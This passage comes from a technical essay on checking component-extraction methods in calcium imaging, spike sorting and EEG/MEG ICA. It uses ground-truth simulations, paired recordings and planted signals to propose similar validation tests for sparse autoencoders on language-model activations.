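Here s(t) is the cell's spiking in frame t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly calcium decays. If γ is 0.9, the time course 10, 9, 8.1, 17.29 means a burst of size 10 in the first frame, no spiking in the next two, and another burst of 10 in the fourth. A drop from 10 to 5 in one frame is impossible, because calcium doesn't clear that fast.

The decay rule also makes false answers less likely to fit. Gillis and Rajkó's condition shows that if cell 1 glows whenever cell 2 does, plain NMF can't rule out an answer that subtracts a little of cell 2's time course from cell 1's. Such overlap can easily happen in a busy recording because calcium lingers. But if both cells decay at the same rate, subtracting the time courses also subtracts the spikes. The result then breaks the decay rule if cell 2 spikes in even one frame in which cell 1 doesn't,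 which happens often because spikes are brief.

The algorithm alternates between footprints and time courses:

1. It estimates each pixel's noise level σ and the decay γ. Noise in one frame is unrelated to noise in the next, while calcium persists, so a trace's correlation with its own past separates the two.
2. It places K starting components on spots that look like cells.
3. With the time courses fixed, it updates the footprints one pixel at a time. It chooses the smallest total weight for which the error over T frames stays within the noise, ‖error‖ ≤ σ√T. To save time, it can consider only cells whose current outline covers the pixel.
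4. A median filter removes stray pixels from the footprints and hands them to the background.
5. With the footprints fixed, it updates the time courses one cell at a time, choosing the least total spiking that respects the same limit on the error.
6. It merges overlapping components whose time courses are very similar, drops components that are almost empty, and goes back to step 3 until the answer stops changing.
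7. It sorts the components by their peak activity, and the user decides where to cut off the list.

The noise limit serves the same purpose as the sparsity setting λ in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A microscopist can measure the noise in a video to decide how much error to tolerate. A network's activations contain no measurement noise, so SAE users have to choose λ some other way.

The number of cells depends on the starting spots, the threshold for merging and the final cutoff, and the model doesn't determine any of these. The starting spots also affect which solution the algorithm reaches. *maskNMF* (Pasarkar, Kinsella and colleagues, 2023) notes that existing algorithms can find the correct solution if every neuron has a pure pixel or a pure frame, but recordings of densely packed neurons don't have them.

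The single background image is another simplification, and it works poorly for miniature one-photon microscopes worn by freely moving animals, because light from a thick slab of tissue reaches the camera and the background fluctuates quickly. For these videos, *Efficient and accurate extraction of in vivo calcium signals from microendoscopic video* (2016) keeps the model but rebuilds the background at each pixel from the pixels around it.

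### Five ways to check the output

Benisty and colleagues review five ways of validating the cells and time courses that such a program returns. The most basic is manual annotation, in which someone outlines the cells on a summary image, such as the average of all frames. Each outline the program matches counts as a hit. The outlines don't include time courses, and annotators tend to leave out cells that rarely fire. So a component that matches no outline might be a missed cell, a fragment of a cell, or noise, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Experts also disagree about what to outline. Electron microscopy of the same tissue shows where the cells are, but not their activity.

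Recording a cell with an electrode during imaging gives the most direct evidence available of its activity. Spike sorting, which separates neurons in electrode recordings, relies on this kind of evidence too. But an experimenter can only record a few cells at a time this way, and they are usually in focus, bright and often active. The indicator is also imperfect. Benisty and colleagues cite paired recordings in which imaging sometimes missed 70% to 80% of individual spikes, and a demixing algorithm can't recover spikes that don't appear in the video.

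A simulation provides the footprint and time course of every cell, but a simple one can build in the same assumptions as the algorithm being tested. If a researcher adds up footprints, decaying time courses and Gaussian noise, the video is a sample from the CNMF model, and CNMF will probably do well on it even if real brains don't fit that model. Very detailed simulations take enormous computing power and model things that are irrelevant to the test.

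Comparing the extracted signals with external variables is a looser check. Neurons in the visual cortex should respond when a picture appears, and activity across the cortex should rise when a mouse starts to run. But animals also fidget, which makes responses vary from trial to trial and from cell to cell, so researchers usually average over dozens of presentations and many cells. This average can confirm that the recording contains visual responses, but it is weak evidence that the program assigned them to the right neurons.

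The last method, self-consistency, needs only the video. If the program reports that a cell fired in certain frames, the cell's shape should be visible in those frames. Checking this can expose activity that the program wrongly attributed to the cell. It can't reveal cells that the program missed, and a patch of neuropil that lights up will pass the check even though it isn't a cell.

### A simulated block of cortex

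The most thorough simulation test comes from Song, Gauthier and colleagues (2021), in *Neural anatomy and optical microscopy (NAOMi) simulation for evaluating calcium imaging methods*. NAOMi simulates the tissue and the microscope instead of the mixing model. It generates blood vessels, places cell bodies between them, and adds dendrites and axons, with sizes and densities from anatomical measurements. Then it generates spikes, converts them into calcium and fluorescence with nonlinear equations, and calculates how the tissue distorts the laser beam. Finally, it simulates scanning one plane, including brain motion and the random arrival of photons.

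For the main test, the team simulated a 20,000-frame video, about 11 minutes long, of a block of mouse visual cortex measuring 500 by 500 by 100 micrometers. The video resembled real recordings from that brain area in its distribution of pixel values, its spatial detail and the share of variance in each principal component. This comparison can reveal that simulated videos look wrong, but it can't confirm that the neural activity simulated to produce them is realistic.

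They ran three programs on the video: the 2017 release of CNMF, the 2017 release of the popular package Suite2p, and a method that applies PCA and then ICA. A component counted as a match for a simulated cell if their pixels overlapped by 50% and their time courses had a correlation of at least 0.1, and as a strong match if the correlation reached 0.5.

| | Components returned | Distinct cells strongly matched | Cells per 100 components |
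|---|---|---|---|
| CNMF | 1,091 | 303 | 28 |
| Suite2p | 661 | 292 | 44 |
| PCA/ICA | 265 | 137 | 52 |
| True footprints supplied | – | 415 | – |

The block contained 8,117 fluorescing sources, but most had no cell body in the imaging plane, only a bit of dendrite or axon too faint to rise above the noise. The bottom row of the table gives the three programs a fairer target. Even with the true footprints supplied and only the time courses left to estimate, the researchers matched only 415 sources. CNMF and Suite2p each found roughly 70% of that number, and they mostly found the same cells, with 273 in common. CNMF also matched eight cells that the researchers had missed using the true footprints, because it removes noise from its time courses.

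What the programs returned besides those cells is more worrying. Some components were split cells, where two or more components each cover a different part of the same cell. If a footprint a is the sum of two pieces a′ and a″, then

ac = a′c + a″c

so the split version reconstructs the video exactly as well as the whole one. The total weight of the footprints is the same too, so the penalty in step 3 doesn't discourage splitting. Only the merging step does, and it depends on a threshold. A cell whose two halves pick up different neighbors may end up with time courses too different to merge. Splitting is why CNMF's large lead in components turned into almost no lead in distinct cells.

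Other components were artifacts, which matched no cell or matched one only weakly. An experimenter without ground truth would probably keep the brightest components and discard the rest, as step 7 of CNMF suggests. Song and colleagues tried this by raising a threshold on peak fluorescence and counting the good and bad components that remained. CNMF and Suite2p produced bright artifacts at much higher rates than PCA/ICA, so an experimenter can't identify the real cells by brightness alone.

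Only about 415 cells were detectable, so a list of 1,091 components must include many that are not cells. Once a program has accounted for the clear cells, any further components will describe the neuropil, noise and imperfectly fitted edges of cells that remain in the video. When the researchers doubled the laser power, CNMF found 424 distinct cells, Suite2p 358 and PCA/ICA 264, but the proportion of components that were correct barely improved. For some programs, brightness became a worse guide than before.

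Newer software has the same trade-off. In *realSEUDO for real-time calcium imaging analysis*, Dmitrieva, Babkin and Charles (2024) compared CNMF with two programs that process frames as they arrive, using a NAOMi video with about 450 visible cells. CNMF found 308 true cells, their own realSEUDO found 201 and the older OnACID found 152, but both real-time programs returned far fewer false components than CNMF. The researchers suggest this is probably because a program that processes the entire recording at once can add up tiny fluctuations until they look like a cell.

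The percentages of cells found in different NAOMi studies are hard to compare, because each study uses its own rule for which simulated cells count. Bao and colleagues dropped small, dim and silent cells from their ground truth, and the brightness criterion alone removed about 60% of the neurons. A program will find a larger share of the remaining cells than of the full set.

### Transients that belong to another cell

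A component can match a real cell and still have a partly false time course. Gauthier, Koay and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and correcting false transients in calcium imaging*, traced this to cells and branches that the program has outlined badly or failed to find. The program still has to account for the light from these cells and branches, so it assigns some of it to the known cells they overlap.

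In a six-pixel example, the program's list contains one cell, which covers pixels 1 to 4. A second cell, missing from the list, covers pixels 3 to 6.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint of the known cell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame A: the known cell fires | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame B: the unlisted cell fires | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The least-squares estimate of the known cell's activity is the sum of footprint times brightness, divided by the sum of the squared footprint. This gives 12/4 = 3 in frame A, which is correct, but 6/4 = 1.5 in frame B, where the known cell is silent. The estimated time course therefore has a false transient half the size of a real one, and nothing about it looks suspicious. Requiring activities to be non-negative doesn't help, since 1.5 is positive.

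To test a transient, Gauthier and colleagues extract the image of what lit up in the frames where it occurred and correlate that image with the cell's footprint. In the example, the correlation is 1 for frame A and −0.5 for frame B. They also describe subtracting the fitted cell and examining what remains. A true transient leaves only noise, but in frame B the remainder is −1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3, 3, and neighboring pixels clearly have similar values. As a reference, people classified transients by eye, and two graders classified the same 1,834 transients so that the team could compare their judgments.

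Errors of this kind often affected 10–20% of transients in the output of popular algorithms (Benisty and colleagues, discussing the same work, give a range of 15–25%). In a 2018 preprint of the study, 13% of 33,090 transients were false, another 20% could not be classified, and 66% of the cells had at least one false transient.

These errors changed findings about place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. Removing the contamination from one hippocampal dataset reduced the number of place cells identified by 15% and shifted 19% of the place fields by more than 10 centimeters. Checking components against external variables can miss this kind of error. If a silent neuron overlaps an undetected place cell, the signal extracted for the silent neuron will follow the animal's position very well, and the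 false place field will look more convincing the better defined the real one is.

### The SEUDO correction

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose is SEUDO, short for Sparse Emulation of Unused Dictionary Objects. It gives the light of unlisted cells somewhere else to go. Alongside the known footprints X, it has a grid W of small Gaussian bumps, which can combine to form roughly any cell-shaped blob. For each frame y, it chooses the activities φ of the known cells, and the non-negative heights c of the bumps, that achieve the smaller of two costs:

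‖y − Xφ‖²

‖y − Xφ − Wc‖² + λ‖c‖₁ + γ

The upper formula models the frame using only known cells. The lower one can also include bumps, but it adds a penalty of λ per unit of bump height and a fixed penalty γ if any bumps are used (this γ is unrelated to calcium decay).

In the six-pixel example, suppose each bump covers one pixel, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1. In frame A, the known cell alone fits the pixels exactly, so the loss is 0, the bumps stay unused and the estimate remains 3. In frame B, the known cell alone leaves a loss of 27. With bumps, the minimum loss is about 6.6, and the estimate of the known cell's activity drops from 1.5 to 0.25, which removes most of the false transient.

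If the penalty for using bumps is too low, the bumps also absorb genuine activity whenever a cell's real shape differs a little from its stored footprint, and if it is too high, contamination gets through. Dmitrieva and colleagues checked their real-time version against the hand-labeled transients from the original study. At one reasonable setting, it kept 75% of the true transients and let through 24% of the false ones. Measured by fluorescence instead of by count, it kept 98% of the true signal and let through 15% of the false. These figures are better because the transients it got wrong were mostly very small.

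The program also uses the bumps to discover cells, starting with none known. When a blob of bumps appears in a frame, the program stores it as a candidate, then adds it to the list of known footprints if it stays active for enough frames. On NAOMi data, this ran at about 68 frames per second, fast enough for an experimenter to respond to the activity while the animal is still behaving.

### Other ways to reduce misattribution

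Bao and colleagues' program TUnCaT handles contamination differently. It starts from outlines that a person or another program has drawn. For each neuron, it averages the brightness inside the outline, inside each neighbor's outline, and in the surrounding area that belongs to no known neuron. It then subtracts the background and applies NMF to this small set of traces. The surrounding area accounts for light from dendrites and axons, as the bumps do in SEUDO. TUnCaT was more accurate than existing methods on real two-photon and one-photon videos and on NAOMi simulations.

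The self-consistency test can also be part of detection. *Network instability dynamics drive a transient bursting period in the developing hippocampus*, a study of newborn mice, introduces a method that makes a template of how each cell looks when it brightens, typically a ring, and then searches for moments when the change in the image matches that template. Relying on average brightness had produced many false positives in this densely labeled tissue.

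Pasarkar and colleagues try to create the pure frames that dense recordings lack. Because calcium decays slowly, a typical frame shows every cell that fired in the last second or so. Their program, maskNMF, removes noise and then undoes the decay, so each frame shows mostly the cells that fired at that moment, and many frames show a cell with nothing overlapping it. A neural network picks out these isolated shapes, which become the starting footprints for constrained NMF on the original video. The team trained the network on simulated videos with cell shapes from electron microscopy to avoid depending on human labels. The program separated cells accurately in denser data than earlier methods could handle.

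All of these methods rely on assumptions about what a neuron looks like. Estrada Berlanga, Kang and colleagues warn in *Fast and accessible morphology-free functional fluorescence imaging analysis* that this reliance can bias the time courses, and they offer a method that assumes nothing about shape. Avoiding such assumptions matters most for dendrites, which can stretch across the whole image, and for videos of the entire brain surface, where components are regions with no agreed outline. Network features are even less like the compact blobs that most of this software is designed to find.

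### A self-consistency test for network features

The test for false transients needs no ground truth, which makes it attractive for sparse autoencoders. Here is a proposal for how it could work:

1. Choose a latent j whose decoder direction dⱼ has length one, and collect the inputs on which its activation zⱼ is above zero.
2. For each of these inputs x, take the residual x − x̂ and add the latent's own contribution back: e = (x − x̂) + zⱼdⱼ. The result is the part of the input that the other latents leave unexplained.
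3. Compute the cosine between e and dⱼ, both for individual inputs and for the average of e over all of them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a latent with direction (1, 0) fires in proportion to the first. On most inputs where the latent fires, the activations are (3, 0), and its firing is correct. But the dictionary is missing another of the network's features, with direction (0.6, 0.8). When only that feature is present, at strength 5, the activations are (3, 4). The latent still fires at 3, leaving a residual of (0, 4). Adding the latent's contribution back to the residual gives (3, 4), whose cosine with (1, 0) is only 0.6. As in frame B, activity from a missing component is attributed to a known one.

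Averaging e over all of the latent's firings would hide the false ones. If 20% of the firings are false, which is the upper end of what Gauthier and colleagues found for neurons, the average of e is (3, 0.8) and its cosine is 0.97. The cosines of individual firings are more useful, because in the example they fall into two clear groups, at 1 and 0.6.

Real activations would be messier. A transient lasts for many frames, so a microscopist can average its frames to remove noise. A language model produces one activation vector for each fragment of text, and that vector's residual contains traces of every other feature the dictionary represents badly. For a weakly active latent, these traces could easily be larger than the latent's own contribution, making the cosine low even when the latent is correct. A reasonable compromise is to cluster the vectors e and average within each cluster. A cluster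 that points away from dⱼ would be a candidate for a missing feature, much as realSEUDO turns leftover blobs into new cells.

A high cosine can be just as misleading, because step 2 adds dⱼ to the vector that step 3 compares with dⱼ. If the residual is half as long as the latent's contribution, the cosine can't fall below 0.87, whatever the residual contains. If the reconstruction is perfect, the cosine is always 1. The false answer in the three-sensor example reconstructs every reading, so each of its components would pass. The test can therefore reveal that something is missing from the dictionary, but not that the dictionary divides the activations wrongly. To find out how a meaningless latent would score, a researcher could fix one latent's direction at random, retrain the rest of the SAE, and run the test on that latent.

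A firing that fails the test may still come from the same feature as the latent's other firings. A cell's footprint stays the same throughout a recording, at least after software has corrected for motion, so a mismatch means that something else lit up. But features that lie on a circle, such as the days of the week, have no single fixed direction. A latent that points toward Tuesday may also fire for Monday and Wednesday, and the vectors e for those firings will lie on either side of the latent's direction. The test would flag these firings even though they come from the same underlying feature. Running it first on synthetic data with planted features, some of them circular, could show how often it raises such false alarms.

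## Spike sorting: recorded and planted ground truth

When a neuron fires, a fine wire nearby picks up a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The wire usually picks up spikes from several neurons, and spike sorting means working out which neuron produced each one. A typical program detects the spikes, describes the shape of each with a few numbers, and groups similar shapes into clusters. Each cluster, also called a unit, should correspond to one neuron.

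Researchers have checked spike sorting by recording the same neuron in two ways at once, or by adding the spikes of a known neuron to a real recording. They can't check a unit against a cell's outline, as they can in calcium imaging, because an electrode recording contains no image of the cells.

### One neuron, two electrodes

Harris, Henze and colleagues (2000), in *Accuracy of Tetrode Spike Separation*, placed tetrodes (bundles of four wires) in the brains of anesthetized rats and inserted a glass pipette into one of the neurons the tetrode could pick up. The pipette registers every spike of that neuron and no others. From 33 neurons recorded this way, the team chose six recordings of three neurons, and nine people sorted the tetrode data by hand.

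Sorters can mistakenly include spikes from other neurons in the cluster or miss spikes that belong there. For both errors, the table gives the average percentages for the human operators and the percentages for a semi-automatic method, in which a general-purpose clustering program made the initial clusters and a person then corrected them.

| Recording | Humans: wrongly included | Humans: missed | Semi-automatic: wrongly included | Semi-automatic: missed |
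|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 (firing in bursts) | 11.7 | 16.2 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 17.5 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 21.9 | 4.3 | 7.5 |

Individual operators' results varied widely around the averages. On recording 1, 31% of the spikes in one operator's cluster were wrong, but it missed only 2% of the right ones, while another's had 4% wrong spikes and missed 27% of the right ones. Twelve numbers described each spike, and the operators could only look at two at a time, so they drew boundaries in the wrong places. The clustering program used all twelve. Its main fault was splitting one neuron's spikes into several clusters. It divided the bursting neuron's spikes into three clusters because spikes shrink during a burst, and a person had to merge them.

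Harris and colleagues also used the pipette data to search for the best possible elliptical boundary around the neuron's spikes. The semi-automatic method came close to this optimum, so most of the remaining errors were due to overlap between the neurons' spike shapes. The overlap was worst when many neurons fired together, and in one recording human error rates then rose to as much as 50%. This is probably because neurons that are usually silent have too few spikes to form their own clusters, so their spikes end up in other neurons' clusters, a problem similar to the false transients in calcium imaging.

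As in calcium imaging, paired recordings cover only a few neurons. *RT-Sort*, a paper on a real-time sorter, points out that these neurons also tend to have larger spikes and fire more often than most, which makes them relatively easy to sort.

### A check from physiology

After a spike, a neuron can't fire again for about two milliseconds, which is called its refractory period. If many pairs of spikes in a cluster are closer together than that, the cluster must contain spikes from several neurons. When a program has sorted spikes by shape alone, their timing provides independent evidence of whether it sorted them correctly.

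Suppose a fraction f of a cluster's spikes comes from one other neuron, which fires independently of the first. Two spikes picked at random come from different neurons with probability 2f(1 − f), and only such pairs can violate the refractory period. The number of violations should therefore be 2f(1 − f) times the number expected from completely random spikes. At 10% contamination, this factor is 0.18. If a cluster fires 10 times per second for ten minutes, random spikes would produce about 120 pairs closer together than the refractory period, so 10% contamination produces about 22 violations, which are easy to notice. At one spike per second, the expected number of violations is 0.2, so the contaminated cluster will usually show none.

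The check can also mislead when there are plenty of spikes. One operator in the Harris study produced a cluster in which 43% of the spikes were wrong, yet the histogram of its spike intervals seemed to show a normal refractory gap. The neuron fired in bursts, which created such tall peaks on either side of the gap that the violations looked negligible. The correct comparison is between the violations and the histogram's level at long intervals, which the bursts don't affect.

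Some sorters already use the refractory period, so it is a weaker test of their output. Kilosort4 (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024, *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*) uses it when determining whether two clusters belong to the same neuron. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (Magland, Jun and colleagues, 2020) compared the rate of refractory-period violations with true accuracy for five sorters on one set of simulated recordings. The rate predicted accuracy for only one of the five, IronClust.

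Network features have no refractory period, so a researcher can look for impossible firings only after deciding what a latent represents. A latent for the first word of a document should fire at most once per document. If it fires twice, it may still be a genuine feature that the researcher has misinterpreted. The refractory check, by contrast, applies to every neuron, whatever the neuron responds to.

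### When sorters disagree

SpikeForest is a public benchmark of ten sorters on 650 recordings with about 35,000 known neurons. Most of the recordings are simulated, some are paired, and a few have only human sorting as a reference. For each known neuron, the benchmark finds the sorter's best-matching unit and computes its accuracy, which is the number of correct spikes divided by the sum of correct, missed and wrongly included spikes. No sorter was best on every set of recordings, but four were each among the most accurate on at least six sets.

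This scoring does not penalize a sorter for returning extra units that match no ground-truth unit. On real paired recordings, wrongly included spikes were generally a bigger problem than missed ones, but on simulated recordings the reverse was often true. Magland and colleagues take this to suggest that even sophisticated simulations may not reproduce the noise and firing patterns of real brains.

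A laboratory without ground truth can run several sorters and keep the units they agree on. Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, tried this with six sorters on 15 minutes of data recorded from a mouse with a Neuropixels probe, a needle with hundreds of recording sites. The sorters returned between 187 and 628 units each, and 2,031 in total. Two units counted as the same if at least half their spikes matched. By this lenient standard, only 33 units appeared in all six outputs, and 263 appeared in at least two.

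To test whether the agreed units were correct, the team ran the same sorters on a simulated recording of 250 neurons. At most four of any sorter's false units had a match in another sorter's output, while more than one sorter found most of the real neurons. Agreement therefore predicted correctness well. Checking Kilosort2's units against IronClust's identified 96% of the false units and 95% of the true ones. With other small groups of sorters, however, keeping only agreed units could discard many real neurons that only one sorter had found.

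The evidence from the mouse recording is weaker. Two experts reviewed Kilosort2's output by hand. The units they kept matched 85% and 90% of the Kilosort2 units that another sorter had also found, but only 19% and 24% of the rest. The experts disagreed on a third of the units, and they may make some of the same mistakes as the sorters.

Agreement between sorters is useful evidence here because they make different mistakes. It would be weaker evidence if they shared a flaw, such as splitting bursting neurons in the same place. Agreement also favors neurons with large spikes, which every sorter finds easily. The same two limits apply to features that several SAEs share.

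### Planted neurons

To create hybrid ground truth, researchers add the spikes of a known neuron to a real recording. They take an average spike shape from a library or an earlier recording, choose the firing times, and add the shape to the voltage at each time. The noise, the other neurons and any probe movement are still those of the real recording.

Pachitariu and colleagues planted 300 neurons in three recordings in which the probe had barely moved. They took spike shapes from well-isolated units and shifted them along the probe. Kilosort4 did best, and every version of Kilosort except the first outperformed all the competing sorters. But this test favors neurons that are easy to isolate, because the planted shapes came from units that had already been isolated.

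*Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* (Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent hybrid benchmark. The team planted only ten neurons at a time, to avoid changing the character of the recording, and repeated this until they had planted 4,800 across two types of probe. The planted spikes followed the estimated movement of the probe. Kilosort4 found 3,652 of the neurons with an accuracy of at least 0.2, and the older Kilosort2.5 found 3,046. The planted neurons fired at random times, independently of their neighbors, at an average of 15 spikes per second. The team says it remains to be tested whether more realistic planting would change the scores.

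A hybrid recording can't show how many of a sorter's units are false, because a unit that matches no planted neuron may be a real neuron from the original recording. Counting false units requires a full simulation, but the Kilosort developers argue that unrealistic spike shapes explain the many false units attributed to Kilosort in earlier simulations. *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026) again reports many false units from Kilosort4, particularly when the probe moved, but the spike shapes in its simulations also came from a mathematical model.

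Garcia and colleagues tested each step of sorting separately, supplying it with the correct output of the previous step. Even when they gave the clustering step the true time of every spike and kept the probe still, the best method found only 420 of 500 neurons. Most of the neurons it missed had spikes too small to stand out from the noise.

### Networks with a known program

Researchers can go further with a network and build its whole computation from a known design. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because the program specifies what each part of the network computes, researchers can score an interpretability method against it.

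Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated many Tracr-compiled networks and trained another model to recover each program from the weights. This decompiler reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of test cases, and more than 70% of its programs behaved identically to the originals. This is good evidence that compiled weights are readable, but the decompiler learned from networks that shared a style because they all came from the same compiler, and networks that learn from data have no such common style.

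*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that compiled networks are a poor stand-in for trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. A method could do well on compiled networks and still fail on the overlapping directions that SAEs are meant to separate.

InterpBench therefore trains ordinary-looking networks to follow a known design. It contains 86 small transformers, nearly all based on compiled programs. Each part of the program has an assigned place in the network, and training rewards three things:

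1. The network gives the right output.
2. If the activation in an assigned place is replaced with its value from a different input, the output changes exactly as it would if the same variable were changed in the program.
3. If the activation in an unassigned place is replaced in the same way, the output stays correct.

The third requirement is new. It matters because a network can meet the first two even when the intended design doesn't fully describe it. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one assigned unit carries 3x, while two other units carry x and −x, which cancel. The output is always right, and swapping the assigned unit's value has the right effect, so the network meets the first two requirements. But changing either of the other units alone also changes the output, which the design doesn't account for.

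Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks and one larger one to evaluate five methods of circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network that perform a task. ACDC, which removes connections and checks whether the output changes, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. A faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version rivaled ACDC.

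InterpBench did not score SAEs or any other method of finding features. Each of its networks performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The benchmark can therefore test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether it can separate features that share them.

### Planting a feature in activations

The hybrid method can also test feature discovery in a network that has superposition. A researcher could record a language model's activations on a large collection of text, choose a unit vector d, and add αd to a random 1% of the activation vectors. After training an SAE on the result, the researcher would look for a latent whose decoder direction is close to d and count how often it fires on the altered vectors. As with planted neurons, this would measure how well the SAE recovers the planted feature, but it would not show whether the other latents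 are real.

The choice of α could largely decide the outcome. Suppose d is perpendicular to everything else in the activations. With the SAE objective given earlier, the best activation for a latent devoted to d is α − λ/2, and having that latent lowers the average loss by

p(α − λ/2)²

where p is the share of inputs that contain the feature. If λ is 2 and p is 1%, the saving is 0.81 for a strength of 10 but only 0.16 for a strength of 5. Since an SAE has a limited number of latents, the weaker feature is much more likely to lose its place to something else. Planting features at a range of strengths and frequencies would show where recovery begins to fail, much as spike-sorting benchmarks plot accuracy against the size of the spikes.

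Even at a realistic strength, a planted feature may be easier to find than one that the network learned. It has a single fixed direction, while some learned features may lie on circles. It also occurs independently of everything else, whereas learned features such as tennis and Wimbledon tend to occur together. Its direction is random, so in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost any other given direction, while related learned features may point in similar directions. A harder test would plant features that usually occur with an existing latent and point partly in the same direction.

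Other methods may find planted features harder to detect than learned ones. If a network's neurons are its meaningful units, as Cammarata argues, a method that reads neurons one by one could find the learned features and still miss every feature planted in a random direction. A fair comparison between neurons and SAEs would need some planted features that lie along single neurons and some that don't.

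A feature added to stored activations also has no causal role, because the network never uses it. Training the model to react to a secret phrase would give the feature a role, but the researcher would then know only when the feature should be active, not its direction. That test is closer to a paired recording, in which the pipette records when the neuron fires but the experimenter still has to find its spikes on the other electrode.

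## ICA on brain recordings: false components and repeated runs

Researchers can use a pipette to confirm the spikes of one neuron, but not a component of a recording made outside the skull, where every sensor picks up the summed activity of huge numbers of cells. Because researchers who apply ICA to such recordings have almost no ground truth, they have learned to recognize false components that the method tends to produce and to test whether a component reappears when they repeat the analysis.

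Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields around the head. In the mixing model X = AS, each column of A is a component's map across the head, and ICA looks for independent time courses in S. *Independent Component Approach to the Analysis of EEG and MEG Recordings* (Vigário, Särelä and colleagues, 2000) describes ICA as an efficient way to identify and extract artifacts, such as the large voltages from eye blinks.

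Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain called voxels. A session usually has far more voxels than time points, so researchers use spatial ICA, in which they treat the voxels as samples and look for independent maps instead of independent time courses.

Most ICA programs work in two steps. The first, whitening, transforms the data so that all dimensions have variance 1 and no two are correlated. The second searches for the rotation that makes the components as non-Gaussian as possible. A common measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which for a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian signal and positive for signals that are usually near 0 with occasional large values.

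### Spikes from too few samples

With too little data, the second step can find extremely non-Gaussian components in pure noise. Särelä and Vigário (2003) call this overlearning and demonstrate it on artificial signals and MEG recordings in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*.

Let Z be whitened data with d dimensions and T samples. A component is y = wᵀZ, where w has length one. The d rows of Z are perpendicular vectors in a space with one axis per sample, so the time courses ICA can produce form a d-dimensional subspace. Time courses with mean 0 fill only T − 1 dimensions. If d = T − 1, ICA can therefore produce all of them. For any y with mean 0 and variance 1, the weights

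w = Zy/T

give exactly that y, whatever the recording contains.

The search then picks the most non-Gaussian time course possible, which is a single spike. For T samples, the spike has a value of √(T − 1) at one moment and −1/√(T − 1) at all others, and its excess kurtosis is about T − 5. With 500 samples, that is about 495, compared with 3 for a typical sparse source with a double-exponential distribution.

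A spike can have higher kurtosis than a real source even when d is well below T. The squared length of the data vectors averages d, so if w points along the data vector zₜ, y jumps to about √d at moment t. This one sample adds about d²/T to the average of y⁴. Even Gaussian noise therefore contains components with an excess kurtosis of roughly d²/T, as long as d is more than a few dozen. This can exceed the excess kurtosis κ of a real source once d is above about √(κT), which is 39 dimensions for a double-exponential source and 500 samples.

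Hyvärinen, Särelä and Vigário had tested this in *Spikes and Bumps* (1999). They mixed three 500-sample sources into 500 sensor signals and added a little noise. After PCA reduced the data to three dimensions, ICA recovered all three sources. With 50 dimensions it still found them, but with more noise, and with 400 it returned only spikes. The d²/T rule gives 5 for 50 dimensions, which a real source can match, and 320 for 400 dimensions.

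Real sources also become harder to detect when a recording mixes many of them. If R independent sources with kurtosis κ contribute equally to a signal, its excess kurtosis is κ/R. Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures*, prove a general version of this and compare it with the error in estimating kurtosis from T samples, which is proportional to 1/√T. The excess kurtosis is larger than the error only if R is below roughly κ√T. In a layer with thousands of features, a search that starts from a random direction may therefore have no detectable kurtosis from real features to follow, though it can find spikes from any starting point.

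### Bumps from slow signals

The derivation assumes that each sample adds new information. Brain signals change slowly compared with the sampling rate, so neighboring samples are nearly identical. If a signal stays roughly constant for k samples at a time, the recording has only about T/k separate values, so ICA overlearns sooner. The false components are then bumps about k samples wide instead of spikes.

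The 1999 simulation showed this too. Before reducing the data to 50 dimensions, the researchers smoothed it with a 10-sample moving average. That left about 500/10 = 50 separate values, as many as there were dimensions. ICA had found all three sources in the unsmoothed data, but after smoothing it found none of them and returned bumps instead.

Särelä and Vigário consider the problem more severe when the data have a 1/f spectrum, where power is inversely proportional to frequency. They argue that the strict ICA model can't solve it. One likely reason is that such signals fluctuate on every timescale. A longer recording adds samples, but it also adds slower drifts that each take only a few separate values.

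They suggest two kinds of remedy: making the estimation more robust and modeling the data further. The most common precaution is to reduce the number of dimensions with PCA. In *ICASSO*, Himberg and Hyvärinen used PCA to reduce a two-minute MEG recording of 17,730 samples from 122 channels to 20 dimensions. If every sample were independent, this would lower the kurtosis of a chance spike from 0.84 to 0.02, which would hardly matter. If only one sample in 50 added new information, it would lower the kurtosis from 42 to about 1.

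Because PCA ranks dimensions only by variance, it can discard weak sources or squeeze several into too few dimensions. Artoni, Delorme and Makeig (2018) found in *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by principal component analysis* that using PCA before ICA lowered the quality of the ICA components. PCA may also be an unnecessary precaution for a long EEG recording. With 70 channels (d) and half a million samples (T), d²/T is about 0.01, which leaves a wide margin even if the signals are slow.

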